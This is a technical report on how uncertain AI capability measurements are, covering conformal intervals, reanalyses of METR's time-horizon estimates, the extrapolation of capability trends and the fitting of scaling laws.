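For a 95% interval, this is 95 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, 75 points at 10% and 20 points at 2%. The formula doesn't include the sample size, so adding tasks doesn't change these values. Intervals that are honest over a smoothness class do shrink as tasks are added, however slowly. Barber's result is also stronger because it requires coverage only on average over new tasks, not at every task length.

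How much this should worry an evaluator depends on the feature. If the feature is task length alone, the coin-toss scenario is absurd, because it would mean that a system always passes tasks of 7,201 seconds and always fails tasks of 7,202 seconds. Even a loose limit on the slope excludes it. If the feature is the complete task description, the scenario is realistic, since a system may pass some tasks on nearly every attempt and fail others nearly every time.

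The analyst can also estimate a different quantity. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss replacing the success rate at an exact point with the average over a bin. For independent tasks, the average success rate between one and four hours has an ordinary error bar of about ±18.4 points, whatever the shape of the curve. But that average may differ from the success rate at two hours.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

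Repeated attempts break the deadlock because they can separate a task with a 50% success rate from one that the system always passes. For $m$ independent attempts at one task, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple interval that assumes nothing about other tasks:

$$\text{observed rate}\ \pm\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

At the 95% level, this is plus or minus 48 points for eight attempts and 14 points for a hundred.

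Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, analyzed the cases between a short list of tasks and a continuous feature. With $K$ equally likely tasks and $n$ attempts at randomly drawn tasks, the best interval length is of order $K^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, so intervals can shrink only if $K$ is well below $n^2$. Ignoring constants, with 1,824 attempts this expression is 0.09 for 228 tasks, 0.23 for 10,000, and 1 for about 3.3 million.

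With 10,000 tasks, most would never come up in 1,824 attempts, but the intervals can still be informative. The method starts from a guess at each task's success rate, perhaps from a curve fitted to separate data. The analyst then estimates the average squared error of these guesses from the tasks that come up at least twice, since the spread between attempts at the same task shows how much of the apparent error is noise. If that error is small, a short interval around the guess will contain the true success rate for most tasks. Bad guesses make the intervals longer but don't reduce their coverage.

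The guarantee covers a new task drawn from the same list, but not one drawn from a much larger population. For a task from that larger population, repeated attempts can show how widely success rates vary between tasks, but not where a particular untested task falls in that range.

### Choosing the method on the calibration data

Conformal prediction is also vulnerable to selection. The prediction rule may be as complicated as the analyst likes, provided they choose it without using the calibration data. But they may try several rules and keep the one with the narrowest intervals on those data. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, simulated this with 200 rules and 50 calibration points. Nominal 90% intervals contained the true value about 81% of the time. With 600 calibration points, coverage was between 88% and 90%.

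Choosing the rule on half of the calibration points and computing the interval from the rest restores the guarantee. In one simulation with 50 points, this made the intervals 19% wider than those of the best single rule. A method from Liang and colleagues needs no split, and its intervals were only 7% wider. In their method, the analyst repeats the selection for each possible value of the new result, with the new case included, so that it affects the choice in the same way as the calibration cases. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) offers another correction, but it requires the choice to be independent of the calibration data given the new case's features.

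The ordinary conformal guarantee also requires fixing the coverage level in advance. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that an analyst who finds a 95% interval too wide and switches to 80% loses that guarantee. The paper computes bounds that hold for all coverage levels at once, so the analyst can choose any level afterward.

### New systems and changed settings

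Exchangeability is hard to defend when the new case is a new AI system. Suppose an analyst calibrates a 90% interval using errors in predicting the benchmark scores of many older systems. If the errors are normally distributed and are typically twice as large for the next generation, coverage drops to 59%. Adding more old systems to the calibration set doesn't help, because they don't show how large the new errors will be.

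*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives 90% conformal intervals for Elo scores, which rate AI systems by their results in head-to-head comparisons. Replacing the judge's hard verdicts with softer ones made the intervals 56% narrower on average in each of two data sets. The tests split the data randomly into calibration and test parts, which makes the two parts exchangeable. A system released next year isn't a random draw from today's pool, so the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to it.

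Coverage can drop even when the model stays the same, if the settings used to run it change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models on four benchmarks under 12 configurations. The configurations differed in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Calibrating and testing with the same settings could substantially overstate the coverage that users would get with different settings, and the size of the effect varied between models and data sets.

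Some conformal intervals widen on unfamiliar inputs. *SCALES* (2026), an evaluation pipeline, scales its 90% intervals to the expected size of the error at each input. When its developers randomly changed 20%, 40% or 60% of an input's yes-or-no features, the intervals widened with each increase. The widening is a sensible warning sign, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the altered inputs. An analyst can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on fresh results from the new system, with the settings that users will have, but that requires testing the system whose results the analyst wanted to predict.

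## How uncertain is an AI time horizon when the shape of the success curve is in doubt?

In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even this wide interval depends on the assumption that success falls with task length along a logistic curve. Two reanalyses have since fitted other curves to METR's data, one by Alexander Barry for METR in March 2026 and the other by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

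### From test results to an interval

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite combines 66 very short tasks, 157 from a broad collection called HCAST, and 5 long machine-learning problems from a set called RE-Bench. The 228 tasks form 79 families. Only 31 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the human time. For the 29% of tasks without a usable timing, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

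For each AI system, METR finds the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\Big[S_i\log p(t_i)+(1-S_i)\log\big(1-p(t_i)\big)\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{family size}}}$$

Here $p$ is the logistic curve, $t_i$ is the human time for task $i$, and $S_i$ is the share of the system's attempts at the task that succeeded, usually out of six to eight. The weights $w_i$ keep large task families from dominating the fit.

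METR's bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts estimates how much the horizon might have differed if METR had built a different task suite of the same kind. Every redraw keeps the logistic formula, the human times and the scoring rules fixed. METR also redraws separately for each system. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that a suite that happens to be hard lowers every system's horizon, so the difference between two systems is somewhat less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. Kwa adds that a system's exact horizon is still very uncertain, and has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

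In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which provides an informal test of these intervals. Of the seven systems for which METR lists old and new horizons, six have new estimates inside the old intervals. The seventh, a version of GPT-4, dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. One miss in seven would be unremarkable if the two suites were independent, but they share 155 tasks, so the estimates should have agreed more closely than the intervals required. Having 31 long tasks instead of 14 also tightened the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

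### A slope that was too shallow

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code multiplied the log-likelihood above by 10 and subtracted $\beta^2$ before maximizing it. Subtracting such a penalty is a common way to stabilize a fit, but it made every curve slightly too shallow.

A small error in the slope matters most when the horizon lies beyond most of the data. Suppose we know that a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks. The logistic formula then gives a horizon of $4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 10.1 hours for $\beta=0.6$ and 12.4 hours for $\beta=0.55$. For a weak system, whose horizon is shorter than most of the tasks, a shallower curve shortens the horizon instead. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The bootstrap did not reveal the error because METR had fitted every resample with the same penalty.

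Failures on very easy tasks also make the curve shallower. If a curve predicts 99.9% success, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where the curve predicts 50%. With a 12-hour horizon, the predicted success rate on one-minute tasks is 99.9% for $\beta=1$ but 98% for $\beta=0.6$. AI systems occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the lower slope fits better.

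Barry tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The estimate for 12-hour tasks therefore depends partly on whether the system fails tasks that take a person a few minutes, which has little to do with whether it can finish a day's work.

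### Other curves through the same results

Barry fitted about ten alternatives. Some keep the logistic shape but cap success at 99.5%, or fit it by squared error, which penalizes surprising failures less. Others approach 100% more slowly on easy tasks. One uses a Weibull curve, which is also used to study survival times. Several assume no formula and average or smooth the results at nearby task lengths. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. The choice mattered less for most other systems.

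Barry pulled each system's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. This led to the shared-slope logistic curve, which had predicted best in the earlier cross-validation. With so few tasks, fitting a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information.

For Opus 4.6, Barry's figures imply a horizon of about 8.4 hours with the shared slope, compared with 12 hours in METR's standard fit. But the shared slope does better only on average across all systems and tasks, so 8.4 hours may not be the more accurate estimate for Opus 4.6. If its success rate falls more gradually than older systems' as tasks get longer, the shared slope will understate its horizon.

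### Public tasks and uncertain human times

About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes most 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem where Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded.

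Leaked answers would produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The model also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere, so Barry considers the scores legitimate and thinks the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. That explanation seems likelier, though such checks can't rule out subtler effects of leakage.

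The human times are a larger problem. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

Errors in the human times bias the horizon even if they average out to zero. A task can rank among the longest because someone overestimated its length, so systems with horizons near the top of the suite get credit for longer tasks than they have solved. The errors also weaken the relation between time and success, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon.

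To estimate the size of the bias, Barry added more noise to the human times, refitted the curve 200 times at each noise level, and measured how much the horizon grew. Extending this trend back to zero noise gives a rough horizon for Opus 4.6 that is 36% lower than the standard estimate. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours, for four of the curves. Some of the figures without the noise correction are calculated from Barry's percentages.

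| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, own slope, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Removing the noise brings the curves much closer together, so part of the difference between them came from the human times rather than the shape of the curve. The last column is right at the lower limit of METR's interval, 5.3 hours. No single change moves the estimate that far, but an analyst who made two defensible changes would reach it.

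Other corrections would raise the horizon. When a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR ignores failed attempts because people often fail for unrelated reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also finds that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%, because independent errors largely cancel over many tasks. An error that affects every task in the same direction would not cancel, and one as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. For instance, METR's professionals might be slower than the engineers a reader has in mind, and Kwa notes that top engineers would finish sooner.

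### One difficulty curve for 26 systems

Kwa wrote in January that a flexible curve that never rises would be better than the logistic formula, but that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Barry tried a separate curve of this kind for each system, and it did not predict better. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, fitted one flexible curve for all 26 systems together:

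$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the log-odds of success for system $j$ on a task of human time $t$, and $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and is constrained never to decrease. If $f$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to the logistic curve with a shared slope, which is the baseline.

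Their second version is an item-response model, like the capability index discussed earlier but with individual tasks. Each task has its own difficulty $\theta_i$, which may be above or below what its human time suggests:

$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\text{family effect}+\text{task effect}$$

The model gives tasks in the same family a shared effect, so the analyst doesn't need METR's square-root weights. It also allows repeated attempts by one system at one task to have the same outcome more often than the difficulty alone would predict. The baseline, which treats attempts as independent, predicts that about 60% of system-task pairs will be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

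The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To compare the curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, which makes 12 measures. Both of their versions beat the baseline on all 12, and the baseline beat METR's standard fit on 11.

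Two of the four scores assess the horizon estimate itself, which ordinary cross-validation does not. The score at the 50% level adds a half-point penalty each time the system fails a task shorter than its estimated horizon or solves a longer one. No other feature of the curve affects this score, but it is very noisy. Suppose a system's success rate falls by 10 points per doubling of task length, and an analyst overestimates its horizon by a factor of two. If tasks are spread evenly over the suite, about 14 lie between the true horizon and the estimate. The system solves 45% of them on average, so the penalty per task is only 0.05 points higher with the wrong estimate than with the true horizon. The total difference is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Even a twofold error therefore usually goes undetected for one system, and most comparisons for individual systems are too uncertain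 to show which curve is better. The evidence for the spline comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems.

The pooled evidence still comes from the same 79 families. If METR happened to write unusually hard 3-minute tasks or unusually easy 20-minute ones, every system would show a flat stretch there. A new suite might then show a flat stretch elsewhere, or none.

### Where a flat curve crosses 50%

On a flatter curve, the same error in the success rate causes a larger error in the horizon. If the curve falls by 10 percentage points per doubling of task length, an error of 5 points moves the horizon by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. If it falls by only 2 points per doubling, the same error moves the horizon by 2.5 doublings, or a factor of 5.7. Estimating the horizon as precisely on the flatter curve would require a standard error in the success rate one fifth as large, and so about 25 times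 as many independent tasks.

The logistic formula hides this difficulty by imposing one slope at every task length. METR's interval for another early version of GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The fit gives a definite crossing there because results on much shorter and much longer tasks determine its slope. If success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, nearly any horizon in that range would fit the results almost as well.

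Six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fall in this region. Their new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat stretch may also explain why horizons of this length have been unstable in METR's own work. The GPT-4 version whose estimate moved outside its old interval was one of these systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when METR changed its testing software but kept the same tasks, although part of that drop came from lower scores.

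For the strongest systems, the spline and the baseline nearly coincide. But both assume a shared slope, so their agreement doesn't show whether the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is closer to 8 hours or 12.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's chart measures ability well. When they rescaled the abilities $\alpha_j$ to fit the chart, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2=0.996$), and more closely than their own horizons did. So the ranking and spacing of systems on METR's chart may be sound even where the labels in minutes are wrong.

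### Does any interval allow for the choice of curve?

METR uses the logistic formula in every redraw to compute its intervals, and Barry's alternatives appear next to them as separate estimates. Nguyen and Fithian give point estimates for their horizons and put intervals only around the differences in score. Their cross-validation refits the spline for each group of families but always uses one spline for all systems, with four interior joins. None of these intervals accounts for choosing the slope or spline with the same results that determine the horizon.

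METR could repeat the choice of curve within each redraw. In the earlier pooling example, this greatly improved coverage, though it was still below the stated level in places. A simpler remedy is to report the range from the lowest to the highest interval limit across all the candidate curves. If each interval has 95% coverage when its own curve is right, this range has at least 95% coverage as long as one of the curves is right. If the shared-slope estimate of 8.4 hours had an interval with the same proportions as METR's, that interval would run from 3.7 to 46 hours, and the combined range would be 3.7 to 66 hours.

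Barry defends the published intervals by arguing that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction, and most of the alternative curves give horizons inside them. For recent systems, the choice of tasks does matter more. But that doesn't show that the intervals have 95% coverage, because they are only wide enough to account for the variation between suites. Suppose an interval extends by a factor of 2 each way and the right curve would give a horizon 35% lower. That horizon is well inside the interval, but the estimate is biased by 1.2 standard errors, which reduces coverage to 77%.

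METR's typical factor of 2 looks a little too small compared with the honest intervals from earlier sections, even if the curve bends only gently. For a slope of 10 points per doubling and a curvature limit of 2, the interval for a two-hour horizon extends by a factor of 2.3 each way with 228 independent tasks, and by a factor of about 3.6 if every task family succeeds or fails as a whole. Real families are somewhere in between. Allowing for sharper bends would widen the interval further.

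The bootstrap's account of task selection is also limited because it treats the 79 families as random draws from a larger population that METR never defined. METR acknowledges that it updated the suite without rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. Horizons can also vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. METR's interval applies to more tasks of the sort METR writes, and estimates for other work need separate evidence.

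### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

A system's chance of success on a task whose length equals its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When difficulty varies this much, the 80% horizon depends on whether "80% success" refers to a task of typical difficulty or to the average over random tasks, the two readings from the start of the report. Both readings give the same horizon at 50% if hard and easy tasks are balanced, but they give different horizons at higher success rates.

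The item-response model shows how far apart the 80% horizon for a typical task and the 80% horizon for the average over tasks can be. Suppose the log-odds of success vary between tasks of the same length with a standard deviation of 5, which reproduces GPT-5's pattern of thirds for six attempts per task, and the average success rate falls by 10 points per doubling of task length around the 50% horizon. A task of typical difficulty reaches 80% when its log-odds are 1.4, which happens at about 66 minutes. For the average over random tasks to reach 80%, the typical log-odds have to be about 4.5, because the AI still fails the hardest tasks almost every time. That happens only at about 13 minutes. The reanalysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet described earlier found an even larger gap.

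Someone who hands a system a new task usually can't tell beforehand whether it is one of the hard ones, so the random-task meaning is the relevant one for delegation. Nguyen and Fithian define their horizons this way. METR's formula also predicts success from task length alone, without a separate difficulty for each task, so its 80% horizon is closer to the average over random tasks. But it gets there by assuming that the logistic shape holds well away from 50%. The formula is

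$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The same two numbers determine the 50% and 80% horizons, so if a system improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall. Kwa points this out and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. The 80% figure also changes the most between methods, and Barry estimates that a different curve could double it for recent systems.

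This suite can't be used to estimate horizons at higher reliability levels. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the entire suite contains. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of broken scoring, no system could succeed on more than 98%, and every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

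### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

The warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable dates from May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. At that level, the suite has too few tasks that the system fails, and the horizon depends almost entirely on how the analyst extends the curve. If a system completes 80% of 10-hour tasks, the logistic formula puts its horizon at 100 hours with $\beta=0.6$ and at 40 hours with $\beta=1$. The suite has no tasks of either length to test which is right, so a flexible curve can't help. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may be flat or steep beyond the range of the present tasks, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

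*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next round of results, came out on November 20. It evaluated newer public systems and added diagnostics for the time horizon. The updated suite includes much longer tasks, and recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

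Adding longer tasks would supply more failures at the top of the suite, but timing people on them is expensive, and errors in the human times would matter more. If an expert's estimate of 40 hours is as uncertain as the estimates Barry examined, the 80% range for the task's true length is about 10 to 150 hours. Averaging over many such tasks narrows the range only if the experts don't all err in the same direction.

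## How far ahead can a capability trend be projected?

METR's chart of time horizons is most often used to forecast how capable AI systems will be in a year or two. This is harder than estimating a success curve from test results. An analyst who estimates success on two-hour tasks has results on both shorter and longer tasks, which constrain the curve between them. A forecaster has results only from the past, and two trend curves that match for every past system can diverge without limit afterwards. The coverage of a forecast interval therefore depends entirely on which future shapes the forecaster allows.

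Suppose the best horizon now doubles every 3.5 months, or 3.4 times a year, and we know both the horizon and this rate exactly. Suppose also that the rate can change by at most $M$ doublings per year over the course of a year. After $x$ years, a forecast that assumes a constant rate can then be wrong by up to $Mx^2/2$ doublings in either direction. As a factor on the horizon, the largest error is:

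| $M$ | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 11 |

With $M=1.7$, the doubling time can lengthen from 3.5 months to 7 months within a year. More data on past systems would not reduce any of these figures.

The interval from an ordinary straight-line regression leaves this error out, because it is valid only if the straight line continues. If 26 systems are spread evenly over seven years and typically lie within a factor of two of the trend, the regression's 95% interval for the trend two years ahead extends by a factor of only 2.2 each way.

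### Four trends with the same past

The February 2026 reanalysis that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet two very different 80% horizons also fitted four trends to METR's results. For system $m$ and task $i$, it used the item-response model

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}}=a_i(\theta_m-b_i),\qquad \theta_m=g(x_m)+u_m$$

Here $a_i$ is the task's slope and $b_i$ is its difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of human time. The ability $\theta_m$ is the sum of a trend $g$ in the release date $x_m$ and the system's deviation $u_m$ from that trend. The trend was either a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and it grows faster than that under the quadratic and the fitted power law.

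All four curves predicted left-out results about equally well. Their total log scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error of their probabilities was 0.067 in every case. But their forecasts differed greatly. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, the mean date at which AI systems would complete 80% of random tasks that take a person 125 years was about April 2031. With the levelling-off curve, systems almost never reached a 50% horizon of even one month.

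Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of these shapes would probably fit the older data badly. He expected a straight line and a slightly faster power law to fit best. When the reanalysis was repeated with all the data, the scores narrowed to within about 3 points of each other, and the straight line ranked last. With the older systems included, the data also have a visible kink that no single smooth trend fits well.

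These scores are a weak test of the trend. If the analyst leaves out one result at a time, a system's other results still determine its estimated ability, because $u_m$ can absorb any gap between the system and the trend. The score therefore hardly depends on $g$. A better test is to leave out all the later systems and predict their results from the earlier ones.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its point of fastest growth had already passed. Later results make an early end to growth less plausible. METR's estimate for the best system rose that same month from about 5 hours to about 12, though the interval around the new estimate was very wide.

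The choice of scale can also make growth appear to speed up or slow down. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so steady gains in ability would look like a burst of growth while the best systems pass through that range, followed by a slowdown.

### Choosing a break in the trend

Many forecasters use two straight lines that meet at a break instead of a smooth curve. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new evidence for such a break. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, METR's original report suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. The newer estimates are a doubling every 4 months for systems from 2024 and 2025, and every 3 months for those from 2025 alone, compared with every 7 months in the older trend.

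Starting from a 12-hour horizon, the two paces give very different results after 24 months:

$$12\times2^{24/7}\approx129\text{ hours}\qquad\qquad 12\times2^{24/3.5}\approx1{,}391\text{ hours}$$

The first is about 11-fold growth and the second about 116-fold. In 40-hour weeks, the forecast is either three weeks of work or 35.

The estimated pace depends on the period chosen, even without a formal break in the trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Over two years, these rates give 43-fold, 15-fold and 11-fold growth.

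Uncertainty about how long tasks take people matters less for the trend than for a single horizon, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the whole trend without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but even small errors compound. A 3.5-month doubling time gives 116-fold growth over two years, compared with 75-fold if the doubling time is 10% longer and 197-fold if it is 10% shorter. A bias that grows with task length, such as one caused by using more skilled people for harder tasks, could also change the slope.

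An analyst who searches for the date of a break has another problem. Suppose the true trend is straight, and the analyst tries every break date except those in the first and last tenth of the record, then keeps the one with the most significant change in slope. For evenly spread data with normal noise of known size, the probability that this change exceeds $u$ standard errors is at most

$$2\,(1-\Phi(u))+\frac{\sqrt3}{\pi}\,\log(9)\;e^{-u^2/2}$$

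The first term is the false alarm rate for a break date fixed in advance, and the second comes from searching for the date. At the usual cut-off of 1.96, the formula gives a false alarm rate of 23% instead of 5%. A nominal 95% interval for the change in slope may therefore contain the true value, zero, only about 77% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 2.6 restores the 5% rate.

The opposite error, missing a real break, is at least as important for forecasts, because the most recent breaks matter most and are the hardest to detect. Suppose the growth rate in the same seven-year record of 26 systems rises from 1.7 to 3.4 doublings a year. A change halfway through the record is 4.4 standard errors, and the analyst will almost certainly find it. A change about eight months before the end is less than one standard error, and even an analyst who knows which date to test will find it only 16% of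 the time. An analyst who keeps the old trend because the test found no break will publish a narrow interval around the wrong growth rate.

A break in a trend may also come from combining data from different developers. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the trends in the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company led the field for a time after its own speed-up. Someone who looks only at the best system at each date could take this for two accelerations of the whole field and expect a third. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company may have sped up only once, when it began large-scale training of systems to reason. This hypothesis would lead to a forecast of much slower progress, but the data for individual companies are sparse.

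### Scaling laws

Scaling laws seem to offer firmer ground, because developers can run controlled experiments. They relate a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, to the resources used to train it. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic finding as a predictable fall in loss along a power law as model size, data and computing power increase. The best-known version comes from the 2022 work of Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla:

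$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. For a computing budget $C$, the best model size grows as $C^a$, where $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated $a$ at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. That gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide as the original. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed about 600,000 training runs to get an interval as narrow as the one they reported, and they probably had fewer than 500.

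The mistake arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The program also stopped early on every bootstrap redraw, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values. METR's bootstrap missed the slope penalty for the same reason. The original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

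*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the correction with an interval 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval another way, using the common shortcut of starting the fit to each redraw from the answer for the original data.

Even a correct bootstrap doesn't show how far the curve can be extended. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an example in which two versions of the formula fit the data almost equally well, both within 1% of the smallest possible fitting error. At 300 times the computing power of the largest run, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real data sets, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. The curve is nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference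 in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in computing power, much as a flat success curve makes a time horizon uncertain.

Their remedy is to report the predictions of all the near-best fits. An algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates the smallest fitting error that any point in each box could have. It discards boxes that can't contain a good fit and splits the others until it has guaranteed limits on what the near-best fits predict. These limits are much more informative than one curve, but they are not a confidence interval, because the analyst chooses how close to the best a fit must be, and that choice doesn't determine a coverage level. All the fits also use the same formula.

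A scaling law describes one way of training models, and developers keep changing how they train. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data sets and training recipes of different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A forecast from a fixed scaling law leaves out any future gains from better data and recipes.

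### The faster fall in loss during 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

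Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of loss for 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

Searching for the best break date is unlikely to produce a sevenfold change in slope by itself. But the later slope is estimated from a handful of models spanning less than a year, and forecasts depend heavily on whether it continues. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the later slope and 2.7 years at the earlier one.

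The steep fall could plausibly be a one-time catch-up, in which case the new pace might not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, though not a certainty. Pachocki thinks that AI could instead bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The 13 measurements are consistent with either account.

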